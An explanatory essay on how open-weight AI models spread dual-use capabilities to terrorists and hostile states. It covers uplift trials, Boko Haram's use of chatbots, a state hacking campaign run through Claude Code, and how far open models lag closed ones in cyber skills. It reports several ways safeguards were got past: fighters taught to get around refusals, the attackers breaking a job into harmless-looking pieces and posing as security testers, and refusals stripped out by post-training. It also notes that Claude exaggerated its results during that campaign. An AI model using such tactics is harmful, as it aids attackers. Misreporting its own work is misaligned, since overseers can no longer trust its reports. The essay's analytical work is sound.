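# The spread of dual-use AI to terrorists and hostile states, and what open weights do to a coordinated pause

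## The spread of dual-use AI and what a pause would have to stop

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. The usual example is finding software flaws, which defenders can then repair or attackers can use to break in. Governments have long managed dual-use goods such as chemical precursors and centrifuge parts, mostly by controlling who may buy and ship them. That system fits capable AI models badly because a model is a file, and developers now put some of the most capable ones on the internet for anyone to download. Terrorists and hostile states might use these models to do damage. Freely available models might also undermine a coordinated pause, an agreement among several developers or states to stop or slow work on more capable AI under common conditions.

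The harmful uses of a capability are hard to separate from the useful ones. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face, the main site on which developers share models, had to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents. The safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus blocked its reverse engineering as a suspected attack, so the company turned to downloadable models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, tried removing cybersecurity data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports the company's own result: the model still solved 81% of the problems on a hard cybersecurity test, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. Much of the skill seems to come with general programming ability.

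### Weights, training and compute

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. They start out random. In training, the model guesses the next piece of a text, a program measures how wrong the guess was, and the program then shifts the weights slightly to make the next guess better. The process is like cooks starting with a recipe book full of random quantities and adjusting them after each tasting, many thousands of times, until the food is good. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model, and the chips that supply it. In the kitchen, it corresponds to the ovens and fuel. Running a trained model is like cooking one dinner from the finished book, which takes an oven but none of the earlier trials.

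Post-training is further training of an existing model. Developers use it to adapt the model for their users, and usually to train it to refuse certain requests. Anyone else who holds the weights can remove those refusals by much the same method. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one until it produces similar outputs. This requires many outputs from the stronger model, but not access to its weights.

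The comparison with a stolen recipe is imperfect because a person can learn little from reading raw weights, as WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026) noted. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can still use the model.

The hardware needed depends on the model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* adds that the file takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes and that running the model takes a powerful server with several graphics processors (GPUs). Amazon's 1.1-trillion-parameter model, Ergo, needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips in its most compressed version and sixteen GPUs at full precision, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. A person without such a machine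 can rent one or use a copy that a cloud company hosts. A company that hosts the model can watch for misuse if it chooses to, much as the developer of a closed model does.

Post-training can improve an existing model somewhat. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training compute, and reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on the company's internal test of long coding tasks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a Biden-era explainer that adapting a finished model takes far less compute than the initial training. That was a safe statement about models at the time, but the saving may be smaller for today's frontier models, since Moonshot reworked its whole training system to spend more compute on post-training.

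Distillation is harder to document from outside. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and the company had not responded publicly when Digital Trends reported the accusation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese laboratories are widely believed to owe much of their progress to distillation, and that several of them deny it.

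### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Only the developer of a closed model and the hosts it chooses have the model's weights, and customers send it requests over the internet. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its training code and data are public. The term "open source" has stricter requirements. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, distinguishes the two terms because nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data.

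Few developers meet the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition set by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard for open-source licences. None came with the account of the training data that the definition requires. K3.1 Pro's licence also restricts some commercial use. Metro Libre reports that a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. CBS News describes Kimi as both open-weight and open-source, but it is not open-source by Mozilla's test. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), treats release as a gradient, and the columns below mark three points on it.

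| | Closed | Open-weight | Open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders get | Access through an app or programming interface | The weights, often with some code | Weights, code and an account of the training data, under a licence that allows any use |
| Who can run it | The developer and its chosen hosts | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware |
| Who can change it | Customers, within limits that the developer sets | Anyone with data and compute for post-training | The same people, who can also study or repeat the original training |
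| What the developer can do about misuse | Monitor requests, ban accounts, withdraw the model | Set licence terms | Very little |
| Example | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo | A Swiss public model that Mozilla describes |

Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News reports that the company banned the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. If those users had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen the misuse. A licence can forbid such work, but it deters only people who fear a lawsuit. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it.

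### The spread of use and the spread of development

Publishing weights can spread the use of AI, by letting more people apply capabilities that already exist, and its development, by letting more people build models more capable than any that exist at the time. A fraudster who downloads a model to write convincing emails adds to the spread of use but not of development.

Misuse depends mainly on the models people can use, since someone planning an attack needs only one that is good enough for the task. A pause is meant to stop the training of more capable systems, so even if everyone kept to it, every published model would remain in circulation with whatever dangers it already carries. A ban on publishing weights is a separate measure that would not stop closed training runs.

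Use and development overlap in places. A team that post-trains a public model for one dangerous task is doing a little development, even if the result is worse than frontier models at everything else. Engineers also use models to write the code that trains the next model. The obvious target of a pause is training new models from scratch, but an agreement limited to that would not cover the kind of work that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro.

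China is the best-known case of released weights helping new developers. Meinhardt and colleagues report that many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's open-weight Llama model and its architecture, and that more than a dozen Chinese organisations now release powerful models of their own. It is hard to tell how much the weights contributed to this, because the developers include giants such as Alibaba and Tencent, which would presumably have entered the field anyway.

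Download and variant counts alone cannot show how far dual-use capabilities have spread. According to the Stanford brief, 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. That figure counts adaptations of any kind, including a model that a small company tunes to answer customers in Portuguese. CSET cautions that many actors lack the data and compute to do serious research with an open model.

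### The actors

Lone individuals have motives ranging from grievance to ideology. They have little money and no organisation, but some have rare expertise. The FBI concluded that a single government scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States. Terrorist groups, which use violence against civilians for political or religious ends, can pool money and skills but have to work in hiding. Few have got as far as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that recruited trained chemists and made the sarin it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

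Criminal groups want income, so they favour methods they can repeat, such as fraud and extortion. They also have some reason to avoid mass killing, which would bring the full attention of the police and security services. The misuses that CSET lists for the open models available at the time mostly suit these groups, and include scams and deceptive emails that enable cyberattacks.

A hostile state is one that other governments judge likely to use AI for attacks, weapons work or repression. It has a budget, laboratories, intelligence services and time, and it may be able to steal a model that it cannot download. Major powers are states with enough chips, engineers and industry to develop frontier AI themselves, currently mainly the United States and China.

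These classes overlap. North Korean state hackers steal cryptocurrency, as criminals do, to fund their government. The United States and China each regard the other as a potential attacker, but an agreement without either of them would leave out much of frontier development. A policy designed only to deny models to hostile states would therefore not be enough for a pause, because each government would need one of the states it considers hostile as a partner.

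Which class of actor gains most from open weights is less clear than the public debate suggests. Özcan and colleagues write that open release can lower the barrier to misuse for well-resourced actors. They also report a broad consensus that future models will significantly assist motivated people of average expertise, which would shift the concern towards individuals and small groups. Both claims could be true, but for different models and different kinds of attack.

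"Rogue state" is the older and more familiar label for some of these governments. American officials used it in the 1990s for countries such as Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. It has no definition in international law, and critics objected that the United States applied it to adversaries while excusing similar conduct by its friends. They also complained that it implies a government is irrational and that bargaining with it is pointless. The State Department replaced the term with "states of concern" in 2000, but the administration of George W. Bush soon brought it back. Calling a state "hostile" also requires judgement, but the judgement is about how the state is expected to act, which people can debate using evidence.

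### Open releases from 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step. The chip maker Nvidia then had the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, then the world's largest open-weight model according to WAM, on 27 July 2026. The weights of K3.1 Pro followed on 4 November and those of Ergo on 1 December, when Amazon (2026) presented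 Ergo as a model customers could run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data. Two days later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning author Raschka (2026) ranked K3.1 Pro first among all open-weight models and Ergo first among American ones.

### The argument to test

The worry about misuse is justified only if dangerous capabilities reach open weights, nobody can take them back, and they add to what an attacker could do without them. The argument that open weights threaten a pause has four steps, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

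*Dangerous capabilities reach open weights soon after they appear in closed models.* Raschka estimates that the leading open models trail the best closed ones by about three months for China and six for the United States, while Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine. These estimates are for general ability, and the lag for a dangerous skill may be shorter or longer. In October 2026 tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, the open model K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on one benchmark of command-line work but scored 34% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

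*A release cannot be undone.* This is the firmest of the four claims, and Özcan and colleagues and CSET both make it. A website's owner can delete the site's copy of a file but not the copies on other people's disks. LLaMA's weights spread this way even though Meta had never meant to publish them. But a published model does not improve by itself, so the permanence of a release matters more for a pause if outsiders can build on the model.

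There is much weaker evidence that released weights let more developers advance the frontier. K3.1 Pro shows that post-training can improve a strong model within months, but Moonshot did that work on its own model, with its own staff and training system. It would be far better evidence if an outside group reached the frontier by building on K3's published weights.

*A pause is harder to agree on, verify and maintain when there are more developers.* More parties have to accept the terms, inspectors have more sites to visit, and each party has more reason to suspect that someone is still training. But the number of developers that matters may stay small even when the number of downloads is huge. If frontier work still takes a quantity of chips that only a few companies and states have, a pause could bind only those few, and the parties could verify it by tracking the chips and largely ignoring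 copies of the weights.

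## Judging what a model adds for terrorists and for hostile states

Uplift is how much more an actor can accomplish with a model than without it. A model that would pass any chemistry exam adds little for an attacker who is already a chemist, or for one who cannot get the chemicals. Anyone estimating uplift therefore has to consider the attacker and the task before the model.

### How to estimate uplift

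The assessor begins by naming the actor, since a lone man with a grudge and a foreign intelligence service start from very different positions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) attempts to sort such actors before developers release an open-weight frontier model. Next, the assessor chooses a task narrow enough that success is easy to recognise, such as breaking into a particular kind of hospital network, because "cyberattack" is too general to score. The assessor then identifies the part of the task at which this actor is most likely to fail, and compares how often similar people get past it with and without the model. The comparison group should keep everything the actor would have anyway, including search engines and textbooks, so that the model doesn't get credit for facts anyone can look up.

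A small calculation shows why the bottleneck matters so much. Suppose an attack succeeds only if a group has the knowledge (with probability *k*), the hands-on skill (*s*), the materials (*m*) and the organisation (*o*), and suppose these are independent. Its chance of success is then

P = k × s × m × o

For a small group, the values might be 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which gives P = 0.01, or 1%. A model that supplied all the missing knowledge would raise *k* to 1 and double the group's chance of success to 2%. A model that instead coached the group well enough to raise *s* from 0.1 to 0.3 would triple the chance from 1% to 3%. In general, removing a bottleneck that a group passes with probability *p* multiplies its chance of success by at most 1/*p*. A state programme with 0.9 for every factor already has about a 66% chance of success, and perfect knowledge would raise that only to 73%.

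These numbers are invented, and real bottlenecks are not independent, because a group with good chemists also tends to buy the right things. The formula also leaves out how many groups try. If a model makes an attack look so easy that ten times as many groups attempt it, the expected number of successes rises tenfold even if no group becomes more competent, though the police would probably catch more people too.

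### Aum Shinrikyo and the four bottlenecks

A language model most obviously helps with knowledge, because people can write it down. Hands-on skill, which researchers call tacit knowledge, comes mostly from practice. A baker may know a bread recipe by heart and still need years to learn to tell by touch when the dough is ready. Materials include premises and equipment as well as ingredients, and governments watch the sale of some of them. Organisation covers money, secrecy, discipline and the ability to bring everything together at a chosen time and place.

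Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had more people, money, equipment and time than almost any other terrorist group. It had about 10,000 followers in Japan, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and front companies that bought equipment and chemicals. It had time because the Japanese police were slow to investigate a registered religion.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed even though members with university training in biology worked for years on botulinum toxin and anthrax. They released what they had made on several occasions, without any known deaths. In 1993 they spread anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the strain was harmless.

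The sect's chemists did better. Their sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway the next year, and injured thousands. But the plant the sect built to make sarin in bulk never worked properly. Members rushed the batch for the subway because they expected a police raid, and it was impure. A purer batch would probably have killed many more people.

A modern chatbot might have helped the biologists most, because they had money and premises but seem not to have understood why their work kept failing. It could not have given the chemists more time before the raid. In 2024 Drexel and Withers, of the Center for a New American Security, warned that AI could help nonstate groups acquire biological agents faster by troubleshooting failed experiments. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites their warning and adds that agentic systems, which carry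 out many steps on their own, will lower the barriers further.

Al-Qaeda's record is similar. It invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s and may have developed workable chemical devices. It has yet to show a serious operational capability, according to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* describes terrorists' efforts since 2001 as crude and of low lethality, but argues that AI and synthetic biology together could end these failures, partly because terrorists are often well educated. That argument seems fair for Aum's biologists, who had some training and needed a better adviser, but weaker for a group with no scientists, which would face every bottleneck at once.

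### Trials with and without a model

The largest measured gains come from writing tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a trial in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for a virology procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible version as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute marks such instructions on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. It checked the scale by carrying out some of the instructions in a laboratory.

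Odds are easy to mistake for success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1 to 4. Odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

Developers run similar trials and report them in system cards, which describe a new model's tests. In one trial, reported in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out dangerous uplift and released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both decisions were precautions and do not show that a novice could build a biological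 weapon with a model's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether the advantage holds in a laboratory. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. A random half had only the internet. The others also had frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. The participants were given no protocol and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know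 which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues registered one main outcome in advance, the completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the staff tracked.

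Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a slight hindrance as well as a doubling. A 1.4-fold gain at each of three successive tasks would compound to about 2.7, but the results for the whole sequence show no sign of such a gain.

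| | People compared | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Non-experts with models or with only the internet | A feasible written protocol | 4.7 times the odds with models |
| Claude Opus 4 system card | Participants with the model or with only the internet | Score of a written plan | 63% against 25% |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices with models and the internet or with only the internet | Three completed laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% |

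The laboratory trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, so the trial tested knowledge and skill but not purchasing, secrecy or most organisational work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but it had no authority over the design, and the researchers fixed their analysis before they learned who was in which group.

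The study's age is another limit. The models of mid-2025 often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools have since cut such errors considerably. Newer models may therefore avoid the errors that held back the model group in the cloning task, but they may help less with hands-on lab work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what a healthy dish of cells looks like.

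Trials with novices are also poorly suited to answering some of the important questions. Novices may not notice when an answer is wrong or know what to ask next, whereas someone with a year or two of laboratory training could catch errors and use the correct advice. Aum's biologists were closer to the second group. A trial with graduate students might find more uplift, because they could use the advice, or less, because they need it less. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

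People often mistake a fluent answer for a successful attack because they overlook the gap between written and practical work. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The result shows that the safeguards failed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* also presents it as a sign of what these systems can do for attackers, but nobody tried to carry out the plans, and the investigators did not have to raise money or hide from the police. The same limits apply to Tech Against Terrorism's pilot benchmark in *Guardrails Under Test*, which rated almost a third of the models' responses as meaningful uplift.

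Experts still disagree about how much a model adds to plans alone. A 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, published by the policy institute RAND, found no statistically significant improvement in plans for biological attacks made with a language model. In December 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* by Brent and McKelvey. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out that the two used different methods and measured different outcomes, so both may be right. Models also improved a great deal between the two papers.

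### Recorded use by terrorists

A report of misuse may show that a group asked a model for help, that the answer was useful, that the group acted on it, or that the group succeeded where it would otherwise have failed. Only the last of these is uplift in the full sense, and it is the hardest to establish from outside the group.

The most detailed account of an active group's use of AI comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, whose work the *New York Times* covered in July 2026. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that both main factions had set up AI units with paid subscriptions to several chatbots. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions to the units, which sent back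 answers. Foreign jihadists came to the camps with laptops and taught commanders how to write prompts and get around refusals. If a company blocked an account, the users moved to another.

The former members described many uses for AI, including identifying captured weapons, improving explosives, planning raids and reviewing what had gone wrong. "Trial and error can kill you," one former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy." Another man recalled a raid in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said the group later learned from AI to send as few as 20 at a time.

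Juelich's interviews are good evidence that Boko Haram asked chatbots for help, got answers and acted on them, but weaker evidence that the answers helped. She did not measure how much AI had improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Former fighters may misremember, or credit the chatbots with what they learned from losing friends. The foreign trainers also came through networks that had long passed on weapons skills and drone knowledge, so better attacks might owe as much to those networks as to the chatbots.

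The result is known for one case in the interviews. The army had dug trenches around its bases to stop motorcycle attacks, and the faction aligned with Islamic State asked a chatbot how to jump them. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The faction presumably had the knowledge within minutes or hours, but most of the trainees died trying to acquire the skill, a loss few laboratories or criminal gangs could bear.

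The evidence is also somewhat old. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, although HSToday dates some of the foreign training sessions to as late as 2025. Either way, most of what they described involved models much weaker than those of late 2026. Those models probably had weaker safeguards too, and Juelich did not test whether the same tricks would work on current models.

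Other specialists think her findings show a change of degree. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier" in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* and thinks it is less likely to produce new kinds of attack. According to the *Times* account, which ASIS International quotes, terrorist organisations usually adopt technology slowly and selectively. But Boko Haram seems to have adopted AI quickly. Its former members say it began in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release.

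Juelich adds in Homeland Security News Wire that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, used the programming tool Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. This is a clearer case of a model replacing a scarce expert, because a software engineer normally does this work. It would count as full uplift if the rocket flew better than one the Houthis could have built without the tool.

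For biological and chemical weapons, the public record contains less evidence of what models added. Anthropic banned and reported some Claude users, but CBS News quotes only that their use "could support biological weapons development". That doesn't establish how far they got or whether all of them meant harm. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper cites an attack in India in which models "were consulted" about making compounds such as ricin, and takes this as a sign that some capability exists. The case is firm evidence of a request, but much weaker evidence that the answers would have worked.

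Nearly all the recorded use thus concerns guns, bombs and drones, while developers test mainly for chemical, biological and cyber risks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that laboratories should treat conventional threats as similarly important and hire experts on terrorism. The Boko Haram interviews support this. Still, developers have reason to keep testing for biological risks even without recorded cases, because a single biological attack could kill far more people than a better-planned raid. Anthropic has begun to measure models' conventional weapons skills. According to Juelich, its researchers found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously required scarce, highly trained experts.

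### What a hostile state gains

A state that employs chemists, virologists and hackers rarely fails for lack of knowledge. In cyber operations it is usually short of expert hours, since one skilled hacker can work on only a few targets at a time.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 fits this pattern. The company attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The operators used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators split the job into harmless-looking pieces and posed as a security firm testing its client's defences. They relied mostly on widely available hacking tools.

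If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's work. It sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by reporting login details that did not work. Anthropic is also the only source for the estimate, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for others to confirm the account.

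The 2025 threat reports on other states describe more modest gains. In January, Google reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest state-backed users of its Gemini model, mostly for studying targets and writing deceptive messages. It found that state-backed groups worked faster but had not gained new capabilities. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that used a language model to write its commands, and linked it with moderate confidence to hackers of Russian military intelligence. The software used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models through Hugging Face. Those hackers could surely have written the commands themselves, so the case is stronger evidence of how easily a state can use an open model than of what it gains.

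North Korea is an exception to the idea that states have all the knowledge they need. In August 2025 Anthropic described North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at Western companies, to fund the regime with their wages. Many of them could not program or write professional English without Claude, so it gave them skills they lacked, much as it might for a small criminal group. The regime had previously needed years to train people for this work.

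In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected unskilled hackers to gain most in social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, because they started from a low base. It also judged that highly capable states were best placed to use AI in advanced operations. Whether a model helps a beginner or a state more may therefore depend on how difficult the task is.

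This matters because a state can choose a harder task. Its chance of getting into one poorly defended network may already be close to 1, so a model can hardly raise it. Its chance of getting into a hundred well-defended networks in the same week may be close to 0, so a model could raise it a lot. In 2025, UK AISI tested the first model to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. Casper goes further and describes models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as "very superhumanly good" at finding vulnerabilities and at persistent attacks. If he is right, AI no longer just saves a state labour but also gives it abilities that it could not get by hiring more people.

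A state with its own laboratories can train staff, buy equipment and repeat failed experiments, so a model's advice on biological weapons may save it some time. The main restraints on such a state are the fear of retaliation, the risk of infecting its own people and, for some governments, the treaty that bans these weapons. A chatbot doesn't directly weaken any of these restraints, but it could help a poorer state start a programme that the state would otherwise have judged too difficult.

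The CTC Sentinel article considers AI-assisted cyberattacks by hostile states and organised criminals potentially far more serious and more likely than AI-enabled terrorism. The record up to 2025 supports the claim about likelihood, but it is much less certain that the worst such cyberattack would be more serious than the worst AI-enabled terrorist attack.

### Predicting the first major attack

Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Juelich and others, in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to its causes. This one looks for mistakes by AI developers, by the companies that distribute models and by governments. It contains two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical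 terrorist attack may occur.

The authors count a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, thresholds that resemble those in some AI laws. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he thinks the likely kinds of attack are fairly predictable, since developers and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks. He also expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He is vaguer about timing, and speaks of credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

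The Belfer paper usefully makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong, but some details will be hard to judge. Investigators can count deaths, but they will find it harder to decide whether an attack was "AI-enabled", because the attackers may have consulted a model and then done what they would have done anyway. A Boko Haram raid that killed more than 50 people after advice from a chatbot would meet the threshold for deaths but fall outside predictions about cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The expectation about safeguards is also hard to test, because almost anyone would call a closed model's safeguards poor after it was used in an attack. A fair test would require ranking closed models by the strength of their safeguards before the attack.

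Sceptics reply that the recorded harm is still slight. The May 2026 CTC Sentinel article finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operational capability, and argues that they prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA set off bombs with a small mechanical timer that a Swiss firm had made to remind motorists about parking meters. Access is also uneven. Only 13% of people in Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, used the internet in 2025. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

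Juelich's findings, published two months after the CTC Sentinel article, weaken part of its case. The article describes terrorists' use of AI for propaganda and recruitment as mostly low-stakes, and suggests that security worries and limited usefulness may hold back wider adoption. But Juelich found that Boko Haram built AI into its operations in a region with poor internet access, by giving the tools to a few people who served everyone else. The article's claim that AI has not yet produced a new kind of terrorism still holds, and Juelich agrees that no case has reached the level of a mass-casualty attack.

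Exaggerating the danger also does harm. It diverts money and attention from ordinary counterterrorism to hypothetical attacks. *History of Hype* cites the most harmful example, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Bush administration justified partly by the fear that Saddam Hussein would give terrorists weapons of mass destruction, which he did not have. The war and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members.

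The lack of attacks still doesn't show that there is no risk. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They suggest that analysts should systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios and combine them with quantitative estimates. A vivid scenario can make an unlikely event seem likely, but analysts can partly guard against this by naming the bottlenecks in each scenario and asking which of them a model removes.

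A short period without attacks proves little. If attacks come at random at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* = 3. Capable chatbots have been public for about four years, so four years without a major attack would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, only rates above 0.75 attacks a year. For a model released six months ago, the limit is six attacks a year, which is higher than almost any rate people fear.

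The longer record is more informative, because it shows how rarely terrorists succeeded with such weapons before AI. If an attack on the scale of the Tokyo subway attack would happen once every thirty years without AI, and models tripled the rate to once every ten, the chance of four years without one would be 67%, compared with 88% without the models. The calm since ChatGPT's release would therefore be likely in either case.

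## Measuring how soon an equivalent without safeguards can be downloaded

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off the users responsible. This protection loses much of its value once somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model. The lag is the time between the two releases, and defenders can use it to estimate how long they have to fix the weaknesses a new closed model can find.

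### From test scores to months

To measure the lag, an evaluator runs an open model on a test, finds the earliest closed model that scored about as well, and subtracts the closed model's release date from the open model's. The open model's date should be the day its developer released the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026, but outsiders could not run it on their own machines until the weights came out on 27 July.

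UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, applies this method to two open models: DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI) had released that June.

The institute first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or taking apart a compiled program. Eighteen suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of February 2026, so it lagged by four months. Their results were similar at all four levels of difficulty, though with only eight expert tasks, each one is worth 12.5 percentage points. V4-Pro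 matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which makes the lag just under seven months.

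AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models it tested from January to September 2025. The summary slightly understates V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and behind the frontier in cyber skills, so its lag on that test must be at least seven months. Two models are also a small sample from which to conclude that the gap is closing. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may either lack the hacking skill for that step or have lost track of a long task.

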